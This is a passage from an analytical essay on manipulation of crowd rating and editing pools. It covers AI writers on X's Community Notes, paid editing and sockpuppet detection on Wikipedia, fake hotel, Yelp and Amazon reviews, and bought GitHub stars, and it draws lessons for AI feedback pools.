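X now waits for more ratings before it settles the status of a provisionally helpful note, which should reduce the number of notes that appear and then disappear. The delay also gives organised groups more time to act before the note is visible.

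### AI writers

In September 2025 X let AI programs join as writers. They can propose notes but not rate them, so people still decide what appears. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street, covered the first seven months and found 24 active AI accounts. Their output grew from 93 notes in the first month to 8,109 in February 2026, while people continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000 a month.

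| September 2025 to March 2026 | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share that X showed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share shown, among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used for each note shown | 304 | 908 |

The AI notes did better even on politics, where X showed 15.8% of them and 5.7% of human-written notes. AI writers cited more sources, and raters found their notes argumentative less often. Their main fault was correcting posts that didn't need it, such as jokes. The comparison slightly overstates their advantage, since a program can choose the posts where a note is most likely to succeed.

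R Street warned that a few unknown operators could control a growing share of the notes that people see. This happened within months, and the main operator was X itself. Miller and colleagues, who work for X, describe its Community Writer, which wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those shown. In September its six accounts wrote 55% of the notes shown and more than 90% of all AI notes, according to *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), written with two Indicator journalists.

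X's rules let successful AI writers increase their output quickly. An AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes that pass automatic checks for broken links, abuse and opinion. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, and a writer that does badly loses most of its allowance. The hit rate is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all the writer's recent notes that had a fair chance of a verdict. With 15 helpful notes and 5 unhelpful ones out of 100, the hit rate is 10% and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. At 20% it may submit 500.

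Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer is subject to the same limits as its rivals and uses only tools available to them. But outsiders have to pay for X's AI model and for access to posts on X, a frequent source for notes, while X's engineers use both for free. In June the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes, of which X showed 3,600, or one in 67. Few volunteers could afford to draft that many. When *Briefing* included the Community Writer's deleted notes, its success rate was about 9%, similar to other leading AI writers and lower than some prolific human ones.

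The Community Writer works much like RLHF. It drafts several notes, uses a model trained on past ratings to pick the one raters are most likely to approve, and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. It also uses past results to decide which posts are worth a note. This saves the volunteers' time, but a program optimized for approval is unlikely to address claims on which the two camps will never agree. A falsehood that is popular with one side may go uncorrected because a note on it is expected to fail.

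X also has its own interests, since it sells advertising next to the posts and its owner, Elon Musk, often spreads disputed claims about elections. It now runs the algorithm, sets the limits and writes most of the notes that appear. The volunteers still have to approve each note, X has published the Community Writer's code, and nobody has shown that X's notes favour any side. But X can influence which subjects the volunteers consider, since they cannot rate a note that X chose not to write.

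Human writers may also have less reason to stay. The Community Writer submits the first note on 60% of the posts that it and at least one other writer both cover. If volunteers repeatedly find that a program has submitted a note before them, some will probably stop writing, and X's share of notes would then rise further even if its output stayed the same.

### Partisan from the start

The pool of raters was already partisan in the pilot, when it was small and most users never saw a note. Mohammadi and colleagues cite studies of that period in which contributors rated notes by political allies as helpful, criticised posts by opponents and formed separate camps. These contributors had little influence to gain, but people who volunteer to correct strangers probably care about politics more than most, whatever the stakes.

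No published series shows whether the pool has become more partisan since then. Nudo and colleagues report how concentrated the ratings were each year, but for political leaning they only compare busy raters with less busy ones, pooling all the years. Other trends are ambiguous. The share of notes that X showed fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, which could mean that the camps had moved apart or that writers had produced more notes than the raters could handle. Early notes mostly targeted liberal authors, and later ones more often targeted Republicans. This could reflect new contributors or a change in who was posting misleading claims.

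The public data would allow a better answer. A researcher could group raters by the quarter in which they joined, going back to 2021, and compare how one-sided each rater's first 30 political ratings were. Following the same people over time would then separate changes in membership from changes in behaviour, as Lazear did with windscreen installers. The main difficulty is that the algorithm's viewpoint scores are relative, so a score of 0.5 in 2022 may not mean the same as in 2026. Raters active throughout could serve as a fixed point for comparison, provided their own views had not shifted.

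## Wikipedia: volunteer editors and paid editors

Wikipedia turned 25 in January 2026, and anyone can still inspect nearly every edit since its early years. No AI feedback pool has a record nearly as long. Wikipedia's volunteers write articles instead of rating answers, but they also judge each other's work constantly, because any editor can revert (undo) a change, and readers see the text that survives.

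*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that Wikipedia had hundreds of active editors in 2001 and a peak of 56,400 in March 2007. The site received more than 3.5 billion visits in August 2026, according to *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026). One analysis found links to Wikipedia on 67% to 84% of search result pages for common and trending searches. Wikipedia does not pay its editors, but companies, politicians and governments have good reason to pay them.

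### From office computers to hired intermediaries

In Wikipedia's early years, people with a stake in an article often edited it themselves. In 2007 a tool called WikiScanner matched anonymous edits to the organisations whose internet addresses they came from, and exposed people who had changed articles about their own employers. Firms then began to sell editing as a service. In October 2013 Wikipedia's volunteers banned Wiki-PR, a Texas company that wrote articles for paying clients, after linking it to more than 250 accounts. The business continued after the ban. *The ball is in your court* (Smallbones, 2020) discusses Status Labs, a company with the same founders, which Wikipedia had banned since 2013.

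In 2015 volunteers uncovered a larger ring, blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles, most of them promotional pieces about businesses, business people or artists (Price, 2015, *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing*). The ring also used Wikipedia's review of new drafts to find customers for a form of extortion. It approached businesses whose drafts reviewers had turned down, offered to get the articles published for a fee, and in some cases demanded further payments to protect the articles.

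In 2020, French editors posed as customers to find paid accounts. They shut down more than 200 accounts, 80 of which they believed belonged to several French-language PR firms, according to The Signpost's *2019 Picture of the Year, 200 French paid editing accounts blocked* (2020).

The best-documented recent case concerns Portland Communications, a London PR firm. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) published *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, which describes a decade of edits on behalf of Portland's clients, including the government of Qatar. The report draws on six former employees who were involved in some of the work. Wikipedia's editors had caught Portland before, and one former employee recalled that the question was how to continue "without getting caught", so the firm hired a contractor to make the changes.

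The edits were mostly small. They added caveats to bad news about Qatar or moved it below more flattering material, and they obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher there, explains that such changes seem credible because people hardly notice them. Portland and Qatar did not respond to TBIJ, but Portland told the Guardian that it strictly follows the guidelines of all social media platforms.

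The reporters could compare what their sources told them with Wikipedia's public record of edits. As a result, this case has unusually good evidence that paid editors both joined a pool and changed what readers saw. There is no comparable evidence for the AI feedback pools, partly because outsiders can't look up who gave which rating.

### Chatbots and governments

Chatbots have given companies another reason to care about their Wikipedia articles. Developers train models on Wikipedia's text, and many chatbots also look things up there, so an edit can reach people who never open the article. *Wikipedia AI Reputation* (2026), published by the PR trade site Everything-PR, calls Wikipedia the "AI reputation chokepoint" for companies, chief executives and founders. This is good evidence of how the PR industry sees Wikipedia, though the industry profits when clients worry about their reputations.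 It isn't evidence that paid edits have changed any chatbot's answers. Portland's contractor started work years before ChatGPT existed, so the original purpose must have been to influence human readers.

Claims about governments are harder to settle. An article in The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that Wikipedia portrays the Qatari-funded broadcaster Al Jazeera too favorably, and that this is deliberate. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of Qatar, also carried the article. Either paid agents or sincere admirers could have written a flattering Wikipedia article.

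In January 2023 two campaign groups claimed that the Saudi government had infiltrated Wikipedia's team in the region. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, disputed this, according to AFP's *Wikimedia disputes activist claims of Saudi 'infiltration'* (2023). Governments can pay editors or threaten them, and other editors simply agree with their government, but all three kinds of editor might make exactly the same change.

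### What the rules ask of editors

Wikipedia's guidelines discourage people from directly editing articles in which they have a conflict of interest, such as articles about themselves, their employer or their clients. Under the guidelines, they should propose changes on the article's discussion page and let a disinterested editor decide. Since June 2014, the site's terms of use have also required paid editors to disclose who pays them and on whose behalf they edit.

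The disclosure rule lets editors act against someone who hides a payment without first proving that the person's edits were biased. But it also puts honest PR firms at a disadvantage. A firm that discloses its client invites close scrutiny and has to wait for a volunteer to consider each request, whereas a firm that conceals its client can make the change in a minute. The rule works only if concealing a client is risky enough to outweigh that convenience.

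Much of the risk comes from sockpuppet investigations. A sockpuppet is an extra account that someone runs under the pretense of being a different person. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025) describes how editors present their evidence to an administrator, an experienced volunteer with extra powers, who may also consult technical logs. If the case is proven, the administrator suspends the accounts. Mantzarlis reports that Wikipedia has identified almost 28,000 people who ran groups of accounts for deceptive purposes. Many of them were vandals or political partisans, so this is not a count of paid editors.

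Administrators can also restrict who may edit an article:

| Protection | Who may edit |
|---|---|
| None | Anyone |
| Semi-protection | Accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits |
| Extended confirmed protection | Accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits |
| Full protection | Administrators |

English Wikipedia applies the 500-edit rule to whole subjects that attract organised disputes, such as the Arab–Israeli conflict. The rule is a serious obstacle to both throwaway accounts and casual volunteers. A volunteer who makes three edits a week would need more than three years to qualify, while a paid editor who makes 17 a day would qualify in a month and could bill a client for the time.

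### The good newcomers who left

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia began to fall in 2007. Halfaker and colleagues investigated whether the site's quality controls had driven good newcomers away. The alternative explanation was that later newcomers were worse editors, so more of them deserved to have their work rejected.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers randomly sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Reviewers judged each newcomer's first session of edits without seeing the date. They counted a newcomer as desirable if the person at least seemed to be trying to help, even if the edits were poor. The desirable share fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady, but the treatment of desirable newcomers on Wikipedia began to change.

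| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Each of these percentages is based on only about 80 people, so the exact size of the changes is uncertain, but the share who stayed did not recover in later years. Across all years, a desirable newcomer whose first edits were reverted had about 39% lower odds of staying than a similar newcomer whose edits were left alone.

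Reverts in the first session can't explain most of the decline, though. They affected about 12 more newcomers in every 100 than before. If a quarter of those 12 would otherwise have stayed, losing that quarter would lower the share who stayed by about 3 percentage points, but the share fell by 14. Deleted articles, reverts after the first session and a growing number of rules may have contributed too. Halfaker and colleagues found that the chance of staying fell over time even after they allowed for rejection. Their study is therefore good evidence that rejection discourages useful people, but weaker evidence that it caused most of the loss.

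The way editors rejected newcomers also seems to matter. Among desirable newcomers in the sample who were reverted, the share reverted with an automated or semi-automated tool rose from zero in 2006 to 40% by 2010. Such tools save volunteers a lot of work. One program, ClueBot NG, was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. But the tools also made it easier to dismiss people without talking to them.

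Wikipedia's custom is that a reverted editor raises the matter on the article's discussion page and the other editor replies. Experienced editors who had reverted a newcomer by hand replied to 56% of such messages in 2010. Those who had used Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied to 7%. Users of another tool, Twinkle, replied to 53%, so the problem probably lies more in the speed that Huggle encourages than in using a tool at all. (People who choose Huggle may also be less inclined to talk.)

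Wikipedia built these defences mainly against vandalism, libel and poor writing. The steep fall in the share of newcomers who stayed came seven years before the paid-editing disclosure rule, so defences against paid editors cannot have caused it. Nobody seems to have measured how many volunteers the later rules have put off, but the same mechanism should apply. In the participation formula, a rejection lowers D, the satisfaction a volunteer gets from contributing. A paid editor still expects the fee and can open another account.

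Suppose that 1,000 honest newcomers and 10 paid editors join in a month, and that all the paid editors stay. If 25.6% of the honest newcomers stay, paid editors make up 3.8% of those who remain. If only 11.7% stay, the paid share roughly doubles to 7.9%, even though the number of paid editors is the same.

### Power in fewer hands

When newcomers leave, the people who arrived early keep more of the influence. Halfaker and colleagues found signs of this in how Wikipedia makes its rules. Editors adopted 27 of the 217 policies and guidelines proposed in 2005 (12%) and 24 of the 348 proposed in 2006 (7%). By 2011 they were proposing only 16 a year. Changes to existing rules also became more likely to fail, especially when a newer editor had made them.

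Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, looked for the same pattern in 683 other wikis, all hosted by the company Wikia. They were testing an idea from the sociologist Robert Michels, who argued a century earlier that a small group of leaders comes to dominate any large membership organisation and then pursues its own interests. Shaw and Hill had complete records of the wikis' edits from 2004 to April 2010, and tracked what administrators did as each wiki grew:

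- When a wiki had 2.7 times as many contributors, its odds of appointing a new administrator were 19% lower.
- A 1% rise in the number of accounts went with a 3% rise in administrative work by administrators, even when the total amount of such work was held constant.
- The same 1% rise went with a 5% increase in how many edits by experienced contributors the administrators reverted, again allowing for how much those contributors edited.

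These results fit Michels's theory, and the third is the strongest evidence for it, because experienced contributors presumably know the rules. But a wiki that already has enough administrators may need fewer new ones, and some of the reverted edits may have been bad. Shaw and Hill also point out that some wikis stayed much more democratic than others.

An entrenched leadership can be a good defence against outsiders who want to promote a client, but not if the leaders have an agenda of their own. Mantzarlis lists politically motivated groups among those who have tried to get round Wikipedia's rules, and links to the case of a Croatian-language administrator whom the foundation banned for promoting radical-right views. The foundation's 2021 review concluded that a small group of administrators had controlled that edition for about a decade and distorted its content. These administrators themselves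 held the powers that would normally have been used to stop them. Community Notes also has busy partisan raters, but none of them can block another contributor.

### Teaching a program to spot paid editors

Volunteers cannot read every new article closely, so researchers have tried to find paid ones automatically. Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues published *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia* in 2020. Bayer (2020) reviewed it for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper in *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020*.

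The researchers started with 1,006 accounts that past investigations had tied to undisclosed paid editing, and added 98 they had identified by hand. For comparison, they took articles created in March 2019 by people with fewer than 200 edits, and checked that these people did not seem to be paid. They then trained standard statistical programs to separate the two groups using simple features of each article and its author, such as the number of categories the article belonged to and the average time between the author's edits.

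A high proportion of tiny edits, which changed fewer than about ten characters, was one of the most useful clues to paid editing. Paid editors often make about ten trivial changes from a new account to earn the right to create articles freely, then publish a promotional article.

The researchers measured success with the AUROC, the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen paid case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. Their program scored 0.98 for articles. Joshi later developed programs to identify paid editors from their editing histories, and these scored 0.93.

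Despite these excellent scores, the program for articles did much worse in everyday use. In the comments under Bayer's review, the editor who had compiled the dataset wrote that when he last tried the program on new articles, it labelled half of them as paid, "so clearly not much help in practice", though he said it might have improved since. If 10% of new articles were paid for and the program flagged 50%, at least four out of five flags would be wrong, even if it caught every paid article. A high AUROC does not rule this out, because it measures how well the program ranks paid cases above honest ones in the test data, not whether the cut-off suits a different mix of articles.

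### Careful editors leave fewer traces

A deeper problem is that about 91% of the known paid accounts in the study belonged to groups that investigators had caught in only 23 cases. Bayer warns that the program may have learned the habits of those groups rather than what paid editing generally looks like.

TonyBallioni, Heilman and colleagues (2018) list the caught accounts in *Known Undisclosed Paid Editors (English Wikipedia)* and say the list is incomplete. They divide paid editors into three types. The most common type makes just over ten small edits, waits four days, publishes a promotional article in one go and never edits again. The second type is an obvious beginner, often a member of a company's own staff. The third type keeps using one account until someone detects it. They expect this type to be harder to find because it leaves fewer cases and takes longer to show a pattern.

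The tiny-edit clue fits the first type almost perfectly. It would be much less useful against someone like Portland's contractor, who made subtle changes to existing articles and had no need to create a new one. An editor who had supplied some of the training data suggested in the same discussion that firms with rich Western clients probably know how investigators work and adapt. The editor still thought the program worthwhile, because cruder operators produce most of the volume and removing them would free people to pursue the rest.

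Newer detectors have different weaknesses. Raszewski and De Kock used records of 23,610 sockpuppet investigations to train a program that adapts to one suspect's writing style. It uses the short comments the suspect attaches to edits, then checks whether the other accused accounts write the same way. It was more precise than earlier methods, which matters because a wrong match could get an honest editor banned. But the experiments left out more than 40% of the investigations, many of them because the accounts had made too few edits. The program also works only after someone has made an accusation, and it detects shared authorship rather than payment, so it could not identify a contractor who uses a single account.

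ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) grouped edits by similarity of meaning. One group contained edits by nine editors and four known sockpuppets. The sockpuppets had all been updating figures, such as army sizes, in an article on Russia-Ukraine relations. Investigators can use the method to decide where to look, but ordinary editors may be making much the same changes as sockpuppets, as they were in this group.

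AI agents could in principle do the slow investigative work that volunteers do now. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on judging flagged edits. Some edits softened criticism on behalf of an affiliated organisation, some belonged to coordinated campaigns, and some were innocent. The decisive evidence was always on another page. The models scored between 41% and 62%, with partial credit for cautious decisions, and seldom opened the pages they needed. Hints about where to look hardly changed this. The best models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are well behind those of late 2026, which would probably do better. The sample was also small, so the differences between models mean little.

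Wikipedia has been slow to adopt a detector for paid editing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Epic] Paid editing (COI) detection model* is a request for one that developers marked as low priority in August 2016 and that was still open in March 2026. The discussion explains some of the hesitation. A program that looks for promotional writing would also flag fans and paid editors who had properly disclosed their clients. One participant feared that others would use its results without realising how many of the flagged editors had done nothing wrong. Another wanted to move the discussion out of public view because deceptive companies could read it.

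### How much of the editing is paid

Nobody knows what share of Wikipedia's editing is paid. Disclosed editors are hard to count because they may declare a client on their own page, on an article's discussion page or in a comment on the edit, with no standard wording. Undisclosed editors appear in the records only if someone has caught them. Investigators do not examine accounts at random, so the share of suspects who turn out to be guilty is a poor guide to how common undisclosed paid editing is overall. Raszewski and De Kock note that even the share of guilty suspects is hard to calculate, because Wikipedia does not file the cases of falsely accused editors together.

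The known cases do not settle whether paid editing has grown either.

| Year exposed | Case | Accounts | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Wiki-PR | More than 250 | Volunteers linked the accounts |
| 2015 | Extortion ring | 381 | Volunteers linked the accounts |
| 2020 | French-language paid editing | More than 200 | Editors posed as customers |
| 2026 | Portland | Not a mass of accounts, as far as is known; work through a contractor | Former employees talked to reporters |

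The number of accounts an operator uses depends on its methods as much as on how much work it does. A firm that uses a new account for every article will leave a long list when caught, while a careful contractor may do more harm with far fewer accounts. Detection also takes time, so a count of known cases makes recent years look cleaner than they were. The full extent of Portland's work took about ten years to emerge.

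More people probably want to pay for edits than did 20 years ago, because many more people now rely on Wikipedia, directly or through search engines and chatbots. Whether paid edits make up a growing share of the editing depends on how many volunteers have left and how many attempts the defences have stopped. The cases are better evidence that the methods have changed. Staff once edited from office computers, firms later ran hundreds of accounts, and Portland hired someone else to do the work after editors had caught it. Each method was harder to trace than the one before, as one would expect if interested contributors respond to enforcement.

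The French operation suggests a way to estimate how many paid accounts investigators miss. Suppose that editors pose as customers and identify 80 paid accounts, 20 of which routine investigations had already caught. If the 80 are typical of all paid accounts, routine investigations catch about a quarter, so the true number is about four times the number caught. This estimate would probably be too low, because a firm that takes on strangers is likely to be easier to catch than one that works only for clients it knows. Repeating the exercise every few years would show whether paid editing was growing or investigators were getting better at finding it.

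## Product reviews and GitHub stars: ratings that are bought

Economists have measured fake product reviews more successfully than anyone has measured paid editing on Wikipedia, because they know who sells each product and can often see how well it sells. They have used this information to test whether the businesses with the most to gain from good ratings cheat more than others.

### Hotels and their neighbours

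Anyone can review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but the booking site Expedia accepts reviews only from people who booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, used this difference to estimate how many fake reviews hotels produce without deciding whether any particular review was fake.

The researchers expected the owner of a single independent hotel to cheat most, because a company with many hotels has more to lose if someone exposes the fraud. A hotel can cheat by praising itself or by attacking a nearby rival, so they also looked at the neighbours' reviews. The following example uses made-up figures to show how the comparison works.

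| Share of reviews with one or two stars | TripAdvisor | Expedia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels next to a small owner's independent hotel | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| Hotels with no close neighbour | 23% | 22% | 1 point |

The gap of one percentage point in the second row reflects ordinary differences between the two sites' users. The other five points suggest fake negative reviews, which would be six reviews for a hotel with 120 on TripAdvisor.

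The researchers estimated the same number, six, from the real data, for a hotel with an average of 30 bad reviews. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 37 five-star reviews.

The design supports a causal reading if TripAdvisor's users don't like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. In PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews*, TripAdvisor pointed to the personal service at such hotels. That could explain some of the extra praise if Expedia's customers care less about service. It can't easily explain why hotels next to independent ones get more bad reviews, so the bad reviews are stronger evidence of cheating than the praise. However, small owners differ from large ones in both what they gain from cheating and what they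 risk, and the study can't separate the two.

### Restaurants with few reviews

The review site Yelp uses software to filter out reviews that look suspicious. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) treated the filtered reviews as a stand-in for fraud. The software had filtered about 16% of restaurant reviews.

Restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to promote themselves with fake positive reviews, Alabama Public Radio (2013) reported when the study first circulated. Restaurants with more local competition also cheated more, while chains, which gain little from Yelp, cheated less.

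Fake reviews change a restaurant's average more when it has few reviews, which helps to explain why such a restaurant would be tempted to use them. If it has 20 reviews averaging 3.8 stars, 15 fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4.3. A restaurant with 200 reviews and the same starting average would need 143 to reach 4.3. Dishonest votes on Arena likewise move a new model's rating much further than an established one's.

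This study is weaker evidence of causation than the hotel study because it depends on the accuracy of Yelp's filter. Luca and Zervas offer evidence that filtered reviews are a fair proxy for fraud, but if the filter is more likely to flag reviews of little-known restaurants, that alone would produce some of the same pattern. The share of reviews that are fake may also differ from the 16% that were filtered. If the filter caught 80% of fake reviews and wrongly removed 10% of honest ones, about 9% of all reviews would be fake.

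Even so, the two studies have different weaknesses and reach similar conclusions. In both, independent businesses cheat more than chains, and nearby rivals make cheating more likely.

### Inside the market for Amazon reviews

Both of those studies inferred fraud from patterns in the reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) instead observed sellers buying fake reviews. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers, and over nine months they recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for fake reviews.

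The groups were easy to find by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". In 2020 the researchers found about 23 on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members, though many people probably belonged to several. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

A typical deal went like this:

1. The seller posts a picture of the product, and an interested member replies by private message.
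2. The seller gives the member search terms instead of a link, so that Amazon does not see a stream of buyers arriving from Facebook.
3. The member buys the product at full price, which earns the review a "Verified Purchase" label.
4. The member waits about ten days, then posts a detailed five-star review, preferably with photos.
5. The seller refunds the price through PayPal and sometimes adds a commission.

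In the weeks after a seller began recruiting paid reviewers, the number of new reviews roughly doubled and the average rating rose. The rating fell back within two to four weeks, but the product's sales rank and search position were still better more than four weeks later. Sales dropped once the seller stopped buying reviews.

These changes alone don't prove that the reviews caused the sales, because a seller might buy advertising or cut the price at the same time. To test this, the researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted many reviews. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions got little benefit from them but otherwise behaved like the other sellers, so they served as a comparison group. Products whose bought reviews survived sold significantly better. This is good evidence that the reviews increased sales, since the sellers did not choose when Amazon would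 act.

After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, even for new products, and the complaints concentrated on quality. Some economists had argued that fake reviews might be harmless, because a good new product with no reviews attracts few buyers, and its maker might buy the first few reviews as a form of advertising. In that case, later customers should have been satisfied. Ratings are an imperfect measure of harm, but these customers seem to have expected something better.

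The hotel study tests whether people with more at stake produce more fake ratings, while the Amazon study measures what fake ratings are worth to them. The Amazon study also has evidence for three claims that people tend to confuse: that manipulation was possible, that compensated contributors took part, and that product ratings changed as a result. It does not show what share of Amazon's reviews are fake, because the researchers deliberately looked where sellers were buying reviews.

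The sellers wanted reviewers in the United States with a history of reviews. Many of the people they hired were therefore existing members of the pool who began to behave differently, and a check on new accounts would have missed them.

### Stars for sale

Developers share code on GitHub in projects called repositories, and a user who likes one can give it a star. Developers use the number of stars to choose software, and some investors treat it as a sign that a start-up's product is promising. Websites sell stars in batches, and some users trade stars with each other. OceanBase, a database project, once offered gifts to people who starred it.

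He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched for bought stars among the 326 million that users gave between July 2019 and December 2024. Their program, StarScout, looked for two patterns:

- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never does anything else. The program ignored repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, because merchants often sell at least 50 at a time.
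- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within 30 days.

The program found about six million suspicious stars, nearly five million of them through the lockstep pattern. But a suspicious star is weak evidence against the repository that receives it, because fake accounts also star famous projects, apparently to look normal. The researchers therefore counted a repository as having a campaign only if it met two conditions. In at least one month, it had to receive more than 50 suspicious stars, making up most of its stars that month, and suspicious stars had to exceed 10% of its total. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.8 million stars, which were about 1% of all stars in the period.

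Nobody can tell for certain whether a star is sincere, so the researchers could not measure the program's precision and checked it in two other ways. The program detected 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that another team had already exposed. GitHub no longer listed 90% of the repositories the program flagged, compared with 5% of a random sample. This suggests that the program mostly finds bad repositories, although GitHub may have removed some of them for reasons unrelated to stars.

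Campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, 3,499 repositories with campaigns made up nearly 17% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month. The low-activity pattern may inflate the figures for the latest months, since an account that has starred only one project may just be new. But most of the suspicious stars matched the lockstep pattern, which does not have this problem.

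### What the stars promoted

Most of the deleted repositories had names that advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that many were malware. The people with a stake in these ratings were mainly criminals who wanted malware to look popular for a few days. Five in six of the flagged repositories were active for less than ten days. Rising competition among honest projects therefore probably explains only a small part of the surge.

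The researchers read the descriptions of several hundred repositories that were suspected of having bought stars and were still online. AI was the largest category after spam and malware. Many of the AI repositories accompanied academic papers or belonged to start-ups.

| Accused repositories still online | AI projects | Spam or malware |
|---|---|---|
| Reached GitHub's page of trending projects (78) | 32% | 21% |
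| Linked to published software packages (229) | 16% | 10% |
| Random sample of the others (299) | 15% | 31% |

These figures don't show that AI projects cheat more than other projects, because they don't include the share of AI projects among honest repositories. Some repositories may also have been flagged by mistake. The researchers point out that even if the program were 99% precise, it would wrongly flag about 180 repositories, so they named only obviously malicious ones.

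Buying stars seems to have been a poor way to win lasting attention. A repository with 1% more fake stars in one month gained about 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but about 0.04% fewer from then on. A repository with 1% more real stars gained 0.36%, 0.15% and 0.10% more over the same periods. Only 78 of the accused repositories ever reached the trending page, although the researchers could check only five programming languages.

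No sudden mass deletion provided a comparison group, so these figures are correlations. An inexperienced developer might both buy stars and write software that nobody wants. The study also measures success by later stars from real users, so it could miss the benefit to a start-up that bought stars to impress an investor.

### How investigators find bought ratings

Many merchants can be detected by how quickly their stars arrive. Customers want the stars they buy soon, and most of the merchants that He, Kapravelos and colleagues list promise delivery within a week, some of them instantly. The other main clue is shared targets. Two strangers may both like a popular project, but 50 strangers who star the same ten obscure projects in the same few weeks are probably working for the same merchant. Facebook has used the same method against fake likes, and Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigators look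 for similar coincidences by hand.

Both clues depend on haste and repetition, so a patient supplier can weaken them. The ten-day wait in the Amazon deals spreads out the reviews, and some sellers of GitHub stars use accounts that also post code. About 15% of the accounts in the GitHub campaigns had this more realistic mix of activity, and the researchers could not tell whether some of them belonged to genuine users.

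Wording is a less reliable clue. Mayzlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hired people on Mechanical Turk to write fake hotel reviews, and found that these reviews were vaguer about the hotels' layout than those by real guests. But the writers had never been to the hotels, and an employee writing a fake review would know the layout.

Researchers can also set up a worthless project as bait, buy stars for it, and record which accounts star it. Because all of those accounts are paid, the researchers get a sample of people whose motives are known, which operators usually lack. An earlier team collected 1,023 GitHub accounts this way and used them to train a program that flagged 63,872 more. He, Kapravelos and colleagues decided against this method because it would have funded the merchants and created spam. The researchers in the Facebook groups avoided these problems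 more cheaply by recording the sellers' offers without accepting any.

### What a rating costs

Prices are a useful measure of a pool's defences, because suppliers pass on the cost of getting past them.

| Rating | Price | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel review, early 2010s | $5 | An account |
| Five-star Amazon review, 2020 | A full refund; for about 15% of products, also a commission averaging $6.24 | A purchase and a history of reviews |
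| GitHub star, 2024 | $0.10 to $2 | An account |

The refund costs an Amazon seller less than it appears to, because the seller first receives the buyer's money. Suppose a $25 product costs $8 to make and deliver, Amazon keeps $4, and the seller also pays $3 in tax and payment fees. The review costs the seller $15, or about $21 with a commission. That is three or four times the price of the hotel review, partly because Amazon requires reviewers to buy the product.

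Requiring reviewers to make a purchase is a much better defence against fake reviews that attack a rival than against those that praise the reviewer's own business. A hotel owner who books a $150 room in their own hotel to review it gets most of the money back, while one who books a room in a rival's hotel to attack it pays the rival $150.

Amazon also deletes bought reviews, fairly accurately but slowly. It eventually removed about half of all the reviews on the products in the study, but took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had already made the extra sales. The same deletions would discourage sellers far more if Amazon held each review until it had checked it. But new products from honest sellers would then go longer without any reviews, and a shortage of reviews is one reason sellers buy them.

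GitHub stars are cheap to buy because accounts are free and giving a star takes a second. A thousand cost between $100 and $2,000, which is little to a start-up that hopes to raise millions.

### The American rule against fake reviews

Governments can also deter cheating by punishing the businesses that buy fake reviews. In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a rule against fake reviews, which took effect that October. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule forbids businesses to buy or write reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, including AI-generated ones. Businesses also may not reward people for a particular opinion, positive or negative, or publish reviews by their own staff without saying so. The rule also covers fake signs of influence on social media, such as bot followers. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

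Enforcement began slowly. DLA Piper (2025) noted that by December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in one case, against Growth Cave. That month, FTC staff sent warning letters to ten companies, which the agency did not name.

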